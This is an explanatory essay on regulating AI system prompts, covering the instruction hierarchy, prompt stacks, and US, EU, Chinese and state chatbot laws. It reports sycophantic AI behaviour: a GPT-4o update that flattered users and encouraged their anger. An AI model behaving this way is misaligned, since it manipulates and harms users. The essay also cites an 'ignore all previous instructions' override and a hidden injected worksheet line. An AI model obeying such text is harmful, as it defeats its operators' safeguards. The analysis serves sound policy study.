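# Could Regulators Usefully Mandate System Prompts and Deployment Instructions for AI?

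## What system prompts are and what a law could demand of them

A system prompt is standing text that a company gives to an AI language model before the user types anything. The company uses it to tell the model what product it is part of, what tone to take, which tools it has and what to refuse or treat with care. Users usually don't see it. Regulators have become interested in system prompts largely because the prompts are written in ordinary language. An official who cannot interpret the billions of numbers inside a model can read its system prompt, object to a sentence and ask for a different one. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, point out that a US executive order and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already treat these instructions as something governments can examine.

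They also separate two assumptions behind that interest. The first is that reading the instructions reveals what the company intends the system to do, and the second is that writing a constraint into the instructions makes the system follow it. The first can be true when the second is false, and a rule that relied on the second would then produce visible compliance without reducing the risk.

A small example helps to keep the possibilities apart. Suppose a company with a dozen employees sells a homework-help chatbot for teenagers. It has not trained a model of its own. It pays a large AI company for access to one, and its software sends text to that model and shows the student what comes back. The large company is the developer and the small one is the deployer. (OpenAI's documents use "developer" for the paying customer, which is the deployer here.)

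### Text placed in front of a conversation

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes how a chat is turned into such a sequence. The program keeps a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. A template joins the messages into one long string, with markers showing where each speaker's part begins, and the model writes what comes next. The system message usually goes first. The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can use different markers, and a program that sends the wrong ones gets much worse answers.

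So the company's rules and the student's request reach the model as text in the same string. The rules take priority because developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for instructions that conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), the paper that introduced the idea, found that training on examples of conflicts produced far more robust behavior than stating the order in the system message and telling the model to ignore anyone who tries to override it.

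Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, write the policy down exactly. Let $B_0$ be every reply the model could give. Take the roles in order of rank, and let $C_i$ be the replies that the instructions of role $i$ allow. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

The company's instruction to give hints and never the final answer rules out every reply from the homework chatbot that contains the answer. If a student asks for the explanation in Spanish, the chatbot can follow both instructions by giving a hint in Spanish. If another student demands only the answer, no permitted reply meets that demand, so the chatbot doesn't follow it and still gives hints. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, includes a nearly identical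 case. A ninth-grader tells an algebra tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, and the reply marked as correct is a leading question.

The formula describes the aim of the training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, warns that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt. By contrast, if a programmer writes code to show the crisis line number whenever a message contains the word "suicide", the number appears every time, even when the student is writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. But it doesn't appear when the student writes "I don't want to be here any more", because that message doesn't contain the word.

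A sentence in the system prompt has roughly the opposite strengths. A capable model can tell the essay from the cry for help, but it may not act on the difference. It also may not apply the sentence as a lawyer would, since OpenAI instructs its models to weigh the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Tests can measure how often the instruction fails. In one test by Guo and colleagues, a small OpenAI model under a deployer's instructions withheld a tutor's secret answer about 97% of the time, before any extra training.

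OpenAI accepted this trade-off for its own homework helper. *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the company built the feature from custom system instructions, written with teachers and other specialists, because it could then revise them quickly in response to student feedback. OpenAI chose this approach "even if it results in some inconsistent behavior and mistakes", and planned to train study mode's behavior into its main models once it knew what worked.

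### The prompt stack

The homework company's system prompt is one of several texts that reach the model together. These texts make up the prompt stack, which papers divide differently. *Position is Power* (2025) divides it into three layers (developer, deployer and end user). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, which makes ten pairs of layers that can conflict, and the model has to prioritize correctly in each pair. The five-layer version suits the homework chatbot better. The texts below are invented.

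| Layer | Example text | Who writes it | Who can normally see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's message | "This product serves users under 18. Apply the teen safety rules." | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Deployer's system prompt | "You are a homework tutor. Give hints, one step at a time, and never the final answer. If the user mentions self-harm, give the crisis line number." | Homework company | Homework company; the developer's servers also receive it | Homework company |
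| User's settings | "I'm in ninth grade. Explain things in Spanish." | Student | Student and homework company | Student, within the options offered |
| User's message | "Just tell me the answer to question 4." | Student | Student and homework company | Student |
| Retrieved text | The worksheet that the chatbot fetches from a school website | Teacher, or whoever runs the site | Homework company, and often the student | Whoever controls the source |

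The self-harm sentence in the second row is the kind of thing a law might require.

Rules from the developer's own policies rank above all five layers and apply even if no message in the conversation states them. OpenAI calls these "root" rules, and no message can override them, not even one from OpenAI. Retrieved text has no authority by default. If a line hidden in the worksheet tells the tutor to hand over the answers, the tutor should treat it only as information about the worksheet, even though it arrives in the same string as everything else.

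Deployers and users often cannot see all the instructions a model receives. OpenAI may add system messages to a customer's conversations, and the *Model Spec* acknowledges that the customer may not know what they contain or that they exist. The student typically sees only the conversation. Deployers usually cannot see one another's prompts either, as *Position is Power* notes, so the homework company has little idea how its competitors handle the same problem. If the company ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers, there would be no developer's message, and the company would control nearly everything except what the model had already learned in training.

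Whoever controls a system prompt can easily change it. The homework company can rewrite its prompt in a minute, without retraining the model. Developers also do this in their own products. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a January 2026 change to ChatGPT's default personality as a system prompt update. But changes to a developer's own app do not necessarily reach other companies' products. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to the interface through which other businesses use the model, so a homework chatbot built on Claude would not receive them.

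Real prompts are also far longer than the one in the table, and mostly about other things. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and sorted their text by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and operating procedure and about 5% with safety policy. Those shares are rough, because most of the prompts were leaks or reconstructions and the automatic sorting matched the reference labels on only 35 of 48 passages in a pilot check, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if the error is considerable. In a commercial prompt, the self-harm sentence would probably be among pages of directions for tasks such as calling a search engine and formatting a table.

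### Safeguards outside the prompt

The developer can also train the model to offer the crisis number without being told to in the prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to recognize signs of distress and point people to crisis resources where appropriate. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for how ChatGPT should treat 13- to 17-year-olds, and the company revised its guidance on teenagers again in August 2026. The homework company gets whatever training its supplier has done. It may have no practical way to add more, and it would have to check whether protections designed for ChatGPT also work in a product built on the same model.

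A separate filter model can read each message before the main model does, or each reply before the student sees it. It can block text, alert a person or trigger a fixed screen with the crisis number. The filter still runs if a student gets the tutor to ignore its instructions, although filters also make mistakes. In a related approach, OpenAI has used a router to send the parts of a chat that show acute distress to models better suited to them.

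Ordinary interface code can also meet some legal requirements. If a law requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not a person, a timer and a pop-up are enough. The system prompt would be an odd place for this duty, since a language model has no clock unless the software supplies the time, and it might word the reminder differently each time or leave it out. A permanent help button beside the text box also belongs in interface code.

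Age checks happen even earlier. They determine who can use the product and which version they get, so a prompt written for teenagers protects only those the company has identified as teenagers.

Developers describe the prompt as one part of a larger system. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the specification covers the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* tells customers that there is no single correct architecture for a child safety program.

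### Five kinds of rule

An instruction mandate requires a deployed system to carry certain instructions or forbids it from carrying others. The homework company would have to paste the self-harm sentence into its prompt, and perhaps delete a line such as "keep the student chatting for as long as possible." Complying is easy, and an inspector with the file open can check it in seconds. Deciding whether the duty should fall on the developer or on deployers is harder. If the law puts it on the developer, the sentence could end up in every product built on the model, including a crime novelist's editing tool. If it falls on deployers, many small companies each have to get it right. In both cases the rule depends on the second assumption that Neumann and colleagues identify, that the text produces the behavior.

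The same sentence can be the basis of a behavior mandate, which is a rule about what the system does. It would require that students who mention self-harm actually receive the number. If a chatbot has the sentence in its prompt but ignores it, the company has complied with the instruction mandate and broken the behavior mandate; the reverse is true if the prompt lacks the sentence but a filter brings up the number every time. A behavior mandate leaves the company free to use training, filters or code, but someone has to decide what counts as a mention of self-harm and how many failures are tolerable. A regulator could then run a black-box test, sending the chatbot messages and judging only the replies.

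A prompt disclosure rule requires a company to show its system prompt to a buyer, an evaluator, a regulator or the public. A school district might ask for the tutor's prompt before signing a contract. The homework company could hand over its own prompt, but not a developer's message it has never seen. The company might also object to disclosure. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) lists the usual reasons for secrecy, including protecting proprietary methods and keeping users from finding ways around the safeguards.

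Disclosure can also be accurate but incomplete. For each current Claude model, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. When Patsakis and colleagues compared five published Claude prompts with leaked counterparts, the published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200. Safety policy made up roughly a third of the published text and 9% of the leaked text. Tool instructions account for most of the difference in length. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the leaks are complete or accurate. Even so, a disclosure rule would have to specify which version of a prompt it covers, and as of what date.

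A notice mandate requires a company to show users a stated message. The homework company would show "You are talking to an AI, not a person" when a chat opens and again at whatever interval the law sets. Code can do this without changing the prompt, as with the three-hour reminder. A duty to answer truthfully when a student asks "Are you human?" is instead a behavior mandate, because the model composes the answer.

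Instructions for use go from the developer to the deployer and are read by people, not by the model. A law could require the developer to state in writing what its model is suited to and what safeguards a product for teenagers needs, and could require the homework company to follow that advice. Private contracts already do something similar. Anthropic expects organizations whose products serve minors to add safeguards, such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring, and to tell users they are dealing with an AI. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which those organizations should then use, though it cautions that such measures "are not infallible." Anthropic says that it audits these customers periodically, and that it may suspend or close the account of one that refuses to adopt the safeguards when asked or continues to have a high rate of violations.

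## What governments already require

The main AI rules in the United States, the European Union and China do not dictate the wording of system prompts. A US draft purchasing clause of June 2026 came closest. It would have barred federal contractors from using system prompts, among other routes, to put ideological content into a model's answers, but the final clause dropped that ban. Anthropic's contracts go further than these rules, because under them the company may give a customer a child-safety system prompt to use.

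The rules that passed mostly concern messages to users and the chatbot's behavior. A few also let a buyer or an evaluator read the system prompt.

| Rule | Kind | Does it reach the system prompt? | Start date | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14319 and memorandum M-26-04 | Prompt disclosure, optional | Agencies may ask to see it | December 11, 2025, for new contracts | Loss of the contract |
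| US General Services Administration clause | Behavior mandate, with government testing | Only through a duty to "configure" the model | October 19, 2026 | Suspension or termination |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Prompt disclosure to evaluators | Yes | Published July 2025; voluntary | None for declining to sign; the AI Act's own duties still apply |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 26 | Instructions for use | No | Originally August 2, 2026; delay proposed | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
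| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice mandate | No | August 2, 2026 | Same fines |
| New York, 2025 law | Notice mandate and crisis protocol | No | November 5, 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Notice mandate and crisis protocol | No | January 1, 2026; reports from July 1, 2027 | Private lawsuits for $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
| California, SB 1119 | Behavior mandate, notices, risk assessment | Probably, for auditors | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child; private lawsuits |
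| New York, S9051-B | Behavior mandate | No | January 1, 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation |

### Who may read the prompt

The US federal government became interested in system prompts because it was worried about political bias in the AI it buys. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

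That last exception is why the order mentions system prompts. If visible judgments are acceptable, vendors need a way to make them visible. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let vendors do this by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations "or other relevant documentation". A vendor that wants to keep its prompt secret can therefore offer something else, such as test results. Disclosure meets only the openness requirement, so a vendor that revealed a slanted prompt in full would still have to supply a model that answers truthfully.

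The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04, December 2025) lists four things agencies must request whenever they seek to buy a language model: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. The list does not include the system prompt.

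The memorandum puts system prompts in a second list, headed "enhanced" transparency, from which an agency may pick if its planned use calls for more information. An agency can ask for system-level prompts, particularly the instructions on what the model should do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. The memorandum classifies these prompts under pre-training and post-training activities, which is odd because a company can rewrite them without any training. An agency can also ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose the controls it has added, including its own system prompts.

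Suppose the homework company wanted to sell its tutor to the schools that the Defense Department runs for military families. The department would have to request the four basic items, some of which only the developer could supply. It could also ask for the company's prompt. But it might never see the developer's message, because what an agency can learn through an intermediary depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, as the Office of Management and Budget acknowledges.

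The second list also covers changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government, which read literally includes California's. If the company had added its self-harm sentence to satisfy a state law, a federal buyer could ask it to declare the change.

Agencies should write the relevant requirements into contracts as material terms, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum applies to solicitations issued after December 11, 2025, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

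The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning this policy into a standard clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their models followed the two principles. The June draft removed that qualifier, so contractors would have to ensure it. It also listed the ways ideological content might enter a model's answers: the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved references, system prompts and other configuration choices.

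This would have been a mandate prohibiting certain instructions, but a vague one, because it identified the prompt as a place where forbidden content might appear without specifying any forbidden sentence. Officials could disagree about whether an instruction to present both sides of a scientific question was neutral or distorting.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and then weakened the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" its model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively and to acknowledge uncertainty. A system prompt is presumably part of how a contractor configures a model, but the contractor can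 choose what to put in it.

The government kept the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend use of the model at any time. So GSA ended up with a behavior mandate, qualified by the words "reasonable efforts" and checked by black-box tests. A contractor must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. A careless rewrite of the system prompt could trigger that duty, even though the contractor never has to disclose the prompt.

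GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the agency's existing regulation and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and government data passes through it. GSA scheduled the clause to be added on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts open to many agencies.

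The EU asks for the prompt more directly, but from fewer companies. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, agree to give evaluators each such model's specification, including the system prompt. Evaluators need the prompt because it can change how a model behaves, and they may learn little about the version people use by testing the model without it. The homework company didn't develop the model, so it has no duty under the code to share its own prompt.

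### Instructions written for deployers

The AI Act also regulates a different text, the "instructions for use". Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to supply these instructions, which cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow them.

High-risk systems include some used in education, such as those that evaluate what students have learned. A tutor that grades essays might be high-risk, while one that only gives hints might not be. If the essay-grading tutor's instructions for use required a teacher to review every grade, a school that skipped the review would break Article 26 even if the grades were accurate.

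The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as education, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

The US General Services Administration's AI contract clause requires contractors to supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply when compliance depends on how the buyer configures and deploys a model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

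### Notices and crisis protocols

US states were instead worried about how humanlike chatbots affect people who form attachments to them, especially teenagers. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 states with laws on companion chatbots at the start of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

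All 12 laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. They also require a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing the user to help. The laws otherwise differ considerably, including in which products they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. A homework tutor with no memory or personality is more likely to fall under one of those five laws than under the others.

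New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) has the simplest notice. It requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The law requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. It applies to adults as well as children.

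The statute specifies what the notice must convey and when it must be given, but not its wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, a law firm's guide for operators, describes the notice as stating that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions, but Section 1702 contains no such requirement. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation. The money goes to suicide prevention.

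The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into believing it was human. A companion with a human name, a photograph and stories about its childhood would probably need the notice, while a cartoon robot called HomeworkBot probably would not. The operator first judges whether the notice is needed, which gives it some room to decide that its own product is obviously a machine.

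When an operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 always requires it to disclose that the user is interacting with AI. The operator must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Separately, the operator must display a warning wherever users access the service that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

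The crisis protocol doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of rule. It is partly a duty to have a plan, since an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. It is also partly a duty about results, because the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website but need not publish the system prompt, even if the protocol is carried out mainly through a sentence in that prompt.

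From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on the protocols and the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous calendar year. That number leaves out cases where a user needed a referral but didn't get one, so it could be high because the chatbot is good at recognizing when users need referrals or just because it has many users. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

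Other states extended this approach. Washington requires operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practices in deciding how the chatbot should respond to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

According to Tobey and colleagues, several states also prohibit companies from "programming or permitting" their products to claim to be mental health professionals. Colorado's prohibition also covers other licensed professions, such as dietitians and attorneys. A system prompt that began "You are Dr. Reyes, a licensed therapist" would fairly clearly count as programming. These laws in effect forbid a narrow class of instructions, but a company could also break them with a blank prompt if the model made the claim on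 its own.

The EU's notice requirement is similar to California's. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to design any system that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances. That duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and the Commission's proposal to delay the high-risk rules did not postpone it. Unlike the state laws, it falls on the developer of the finished AI system, which may be the homework company if it puts the tutor on the market under its own name. It also covers conversational systems generally, whether or not they count as companions.

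China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for humanlike interactive AI in December 2025. The draft would require providers to tell users that they are interacting with AI and to remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly raised suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. A system prompt cannot fulfill this last duty, which requires staff who are ready to step in.

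### Risk assessments and banned behavior

During 2026 several states went beyond requiring notices and began regulating what chatbots say. Connecticut's law has one of the stricter tests. As Tobey and colleagues explain, most states ask operators to take reasonable measures against certain outputs, but Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. A system prompt can make such an interaction less likely, but it probably cannot remove the capability from a model that would still engage in the interaction under a different prompt or after a clever request.

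Colorado's act keeps the more common approach but also requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages and to include steps for escalating repeated or severe cases in their crisis protocols. On August 11, 2026, the state's attorney general released proposed rules that may affect how Colorado enforces the act.

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is much longer. It became law on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties start on July 1, 2027. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), operators must either determine users' ages through signals from app stores and operating systems, with a fallback if that fails, or apply the main protections for children to everyone.

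An operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarize the results of any tests for each kind of harm the law covers, including severe psychological harm and serious intrusions on privacy. The operator must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. A modification is "substantial" if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. The definition doesn't mention system prompts, but rewriting one to turn a reserved tutor into an affectionate friend would probably qualify.

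SB 1119 also lists 14 kinds of behavior that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when a chatbot talks with children. They include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious or human, expressing romantic interest, discouraging a child from taking breaks, using disproportionate flattery, and helping a child hide their chatbot use from parents. Much of the list could go into a system prompt with little editing, and for a small company that would be the cheapest response.

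The statute doesn't specify whether such a prompt would count as a reasonable measure, but its other provisions suggest that the prompt alone would be weak evidence. Operators must document their safeguards. An auditor's report must also cover the testing that showed whether those safeguards worked, so a company with a well-written prompt but no test results would have little to include there.

Other duties don't involve prompts. By default, a child may use an operator's companion chatbots for no more than one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications are off by default. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is also off, with some qualifications for older teenagers. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also periodically tell the child, in suitable language, that they are interacting with AI.

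Operators need a first independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, so the homework company would have to follow only the rest of the law until then. Auditors can see all documentation reasonably necessary for their work, which in many cases would have to include the system prompt. Operators can require auditors to read it on site and keep it confidential. The public gets only a high-level summary of the findings.

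Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over breaches of the main safety duties.

SB 1119 replaces SB 243's separate duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder, with its own. The new duties begin in July 2027, but the text sets no later date for deleting the old ones, and California statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the following year. The state therefore seems to have no reminder duty specific to minors for the first half of 2027, although SB 243's general notice and crisis protocol remain.

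New York followed with a shorter and stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 9051--B* (2026) defines 12 "unsafe" features and prohibits operators from providing them to any user unless the operator has confirmed by an approved method that the user is not a minor. Under the bill's default rules, a user's own statement that they are an adult is not enough, so an adult who has not been through an age check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

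The prohibited features include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has emotions, outputs framed as its personal opinions, flattery, encouragement of secrecy, and sexually explicit material. The attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

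The law also reaches far beyond companions. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" through a natural language interface, which describes the homework tutor exactly. Several of the tutor's ordinary habits then become doubtful:

- Its prompt begins "You are a homework tutor." New York prohibits outputs implying that the chatbot has a professional relationship with the user or the role of an authority figure.
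- It remembers that the student is in ninth grade. The law bars the use of "matters personal to the user" that the chatbot learned in an earlier session.
- It plays Abraham Lincoln in a history exercise. That seems to be a case of suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human character.

The company could try to claim an exemption for systems that provide only research or technical assistance. To qualify, the tutor must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose." An instruction to discuss only homework makes other topics unlikely, but the model could still discuss them. If the company used filters to meet the requirement, the tutor might also be unable to respond to a student who mentioned self-harm, depending on whether a fixed screen with a crisis number counts as a response.

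New York's list also lacks California's "reasonable measures" qualifier. In California, an operator that had tested its precautions could argue that a single flattering reply occurred despite reasonable measures. New York's definition covers design features that generate a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. An operator might argue that one stray sentence is not a design feature, but the text doesn't settle this. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection and AI governance nonprofit, raised this problem in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), saying that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

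## The case for mandating instructions

Hardly anyone argues that a law should dictate the text of a system prompt. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the contents of such bills under six headings: transparency, age checks, content safety, licensed professions, data protection, and liability and enforcement. None is about what a company tells its model. Some bills do prescribe exact wording, but only for text shown to users. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 659* (2026), for example, spells out a notice that operators must display wherever people use their companion chatbots.

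The case for mandating instructions has to be pieced together from the arguments of people who want something close to it, including legislators, campaign groups, medical researchers who want compulsory disclaimers, and developers who publish safety prompts for other companies to use.

### Cheap text that small companies can use

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on a Friday and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could change the model that fast because it had an older version ready. Training a corrected one would presumably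 have taken much longer.

A regulator could use the same shortcut. If a new problem appeared in chatbots for teenagers, companies could add a required sentence to their system prompts within hours. But the regulator would also have to write the sentence quickly, and the General Services Administration needed most of 2026 to settle one contract clause.

Companies can remove voluntary safety instructions as quickly as they add them, which is an argument for a mandate. *Who Controls the Conversation?* traces edits that xAI made to the prompt of its Grok chatbot in July 2025. On July 9 xAI deleted a sentence telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and three days later it added a similar one.

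The homework company from the earlier example cannot retrain its supplier's model, but it can add a sentence to its prompt immediately. Its problem is knowing what to write. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI therefore published ready-made policy prompts on six subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advised on the policies, said that developers often start from scratch and that these prompts "help set a meaningful safety floor".

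The policies instruct a separate filter model, not the chatbot that talks to the teenager. Their six subjects do not include self-harm, which all 12 state companion chatbot laws cover. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages companies to adapt them. Still, they show that one organization can write safety text for many others. A law could make such text a compulsory minimum, but neither OpenAI nor Torney asks for that.

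Supporters of regulation doubt that every company will adopt a minimum standard voluntarily. Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's SB 243, argues in his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* that technology companies have a reason to keep teenagers hooked, even when this damages the teenagers' relationships with real people. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode gives this some support. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the new model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

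If users prefer flattery, a company that instructs its chatbot to disagree with them, or to let a teenager log off, may lose customers to one that doesn't. Requiring every company to meet the same minimum standard would remove that disadvantage. Some companies have acted without a mandate. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in October 2025. But Burtell and Mahmood (2026), in *AI Transparency*, point out that not every platform has acted. It is unclear how many users a careful company loses.

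### Text that officials and courts can read

Burtell and Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, give an example of how revealing written rules can be. In August 2025 a whistleblower leaked Meta's 200-page internal rules for its chatbots to Reuters. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta removed those sections after journalists asked about them. Readers could see the problem without running a test or understanding machine learning. The document was internal guidance, not a system prompt, but a prompt is just as easy to read.

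Ordinary users seem to want transparency about system prompts. In a survey of 109 people for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, about 68% definitely wanted some, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations. Respondents were most comfortable with prompts about compliance, safety and security. However, 72.5% accepted security risks as a valid argument against disclosure.

Readable text could also help in court. Suppose a student tells the homework chatbot about suicidal thoughts, gets no crisis number and is later injured. In an ordinary negligence case, the family's lawyer would have to establish what a reasonably careful company would have done and show that this one did less, and experts could disagree about both. If a statute required the prompt to include an instruction about self-harm, the lawyer could show the jury that it was missing.

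The lawyer would still have to show that the missing sentence led to the injury, which may be hard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*, an analysis of a draft of the bill, describes damages for people injured "as a result of a violation". Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing else with the information. If so, a rule about what to do after detecting distress might have helped far more than an instruction to recognize it.

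The Raine case has shaped legislation. In the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan calls Raine's death a warning and "not an edge case". She was promoting SB 1119 and its companion bill, which she said would bring real enforcement. The bills' sponsors asked for risk assessments, measures against sycophancy and isolation, and a right to sue, but not for particular sentences in a prompt.

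Burtell and Mahmood want companies to publish their rules, safeguards and test results, so that plaintiffs can use them as evidence that a defendant fell below the industry's known practice. They oppose letting the government choose an AI system's values, and their proposal would not require any particular text.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a widely endorsed model bill from consumer groups, would make lawsuits easier in another way. Its January 2026 version would hold a company liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the company took all reasonable care, so a plaintiff would not need to find a sentence missing from the chatbot's instructions.

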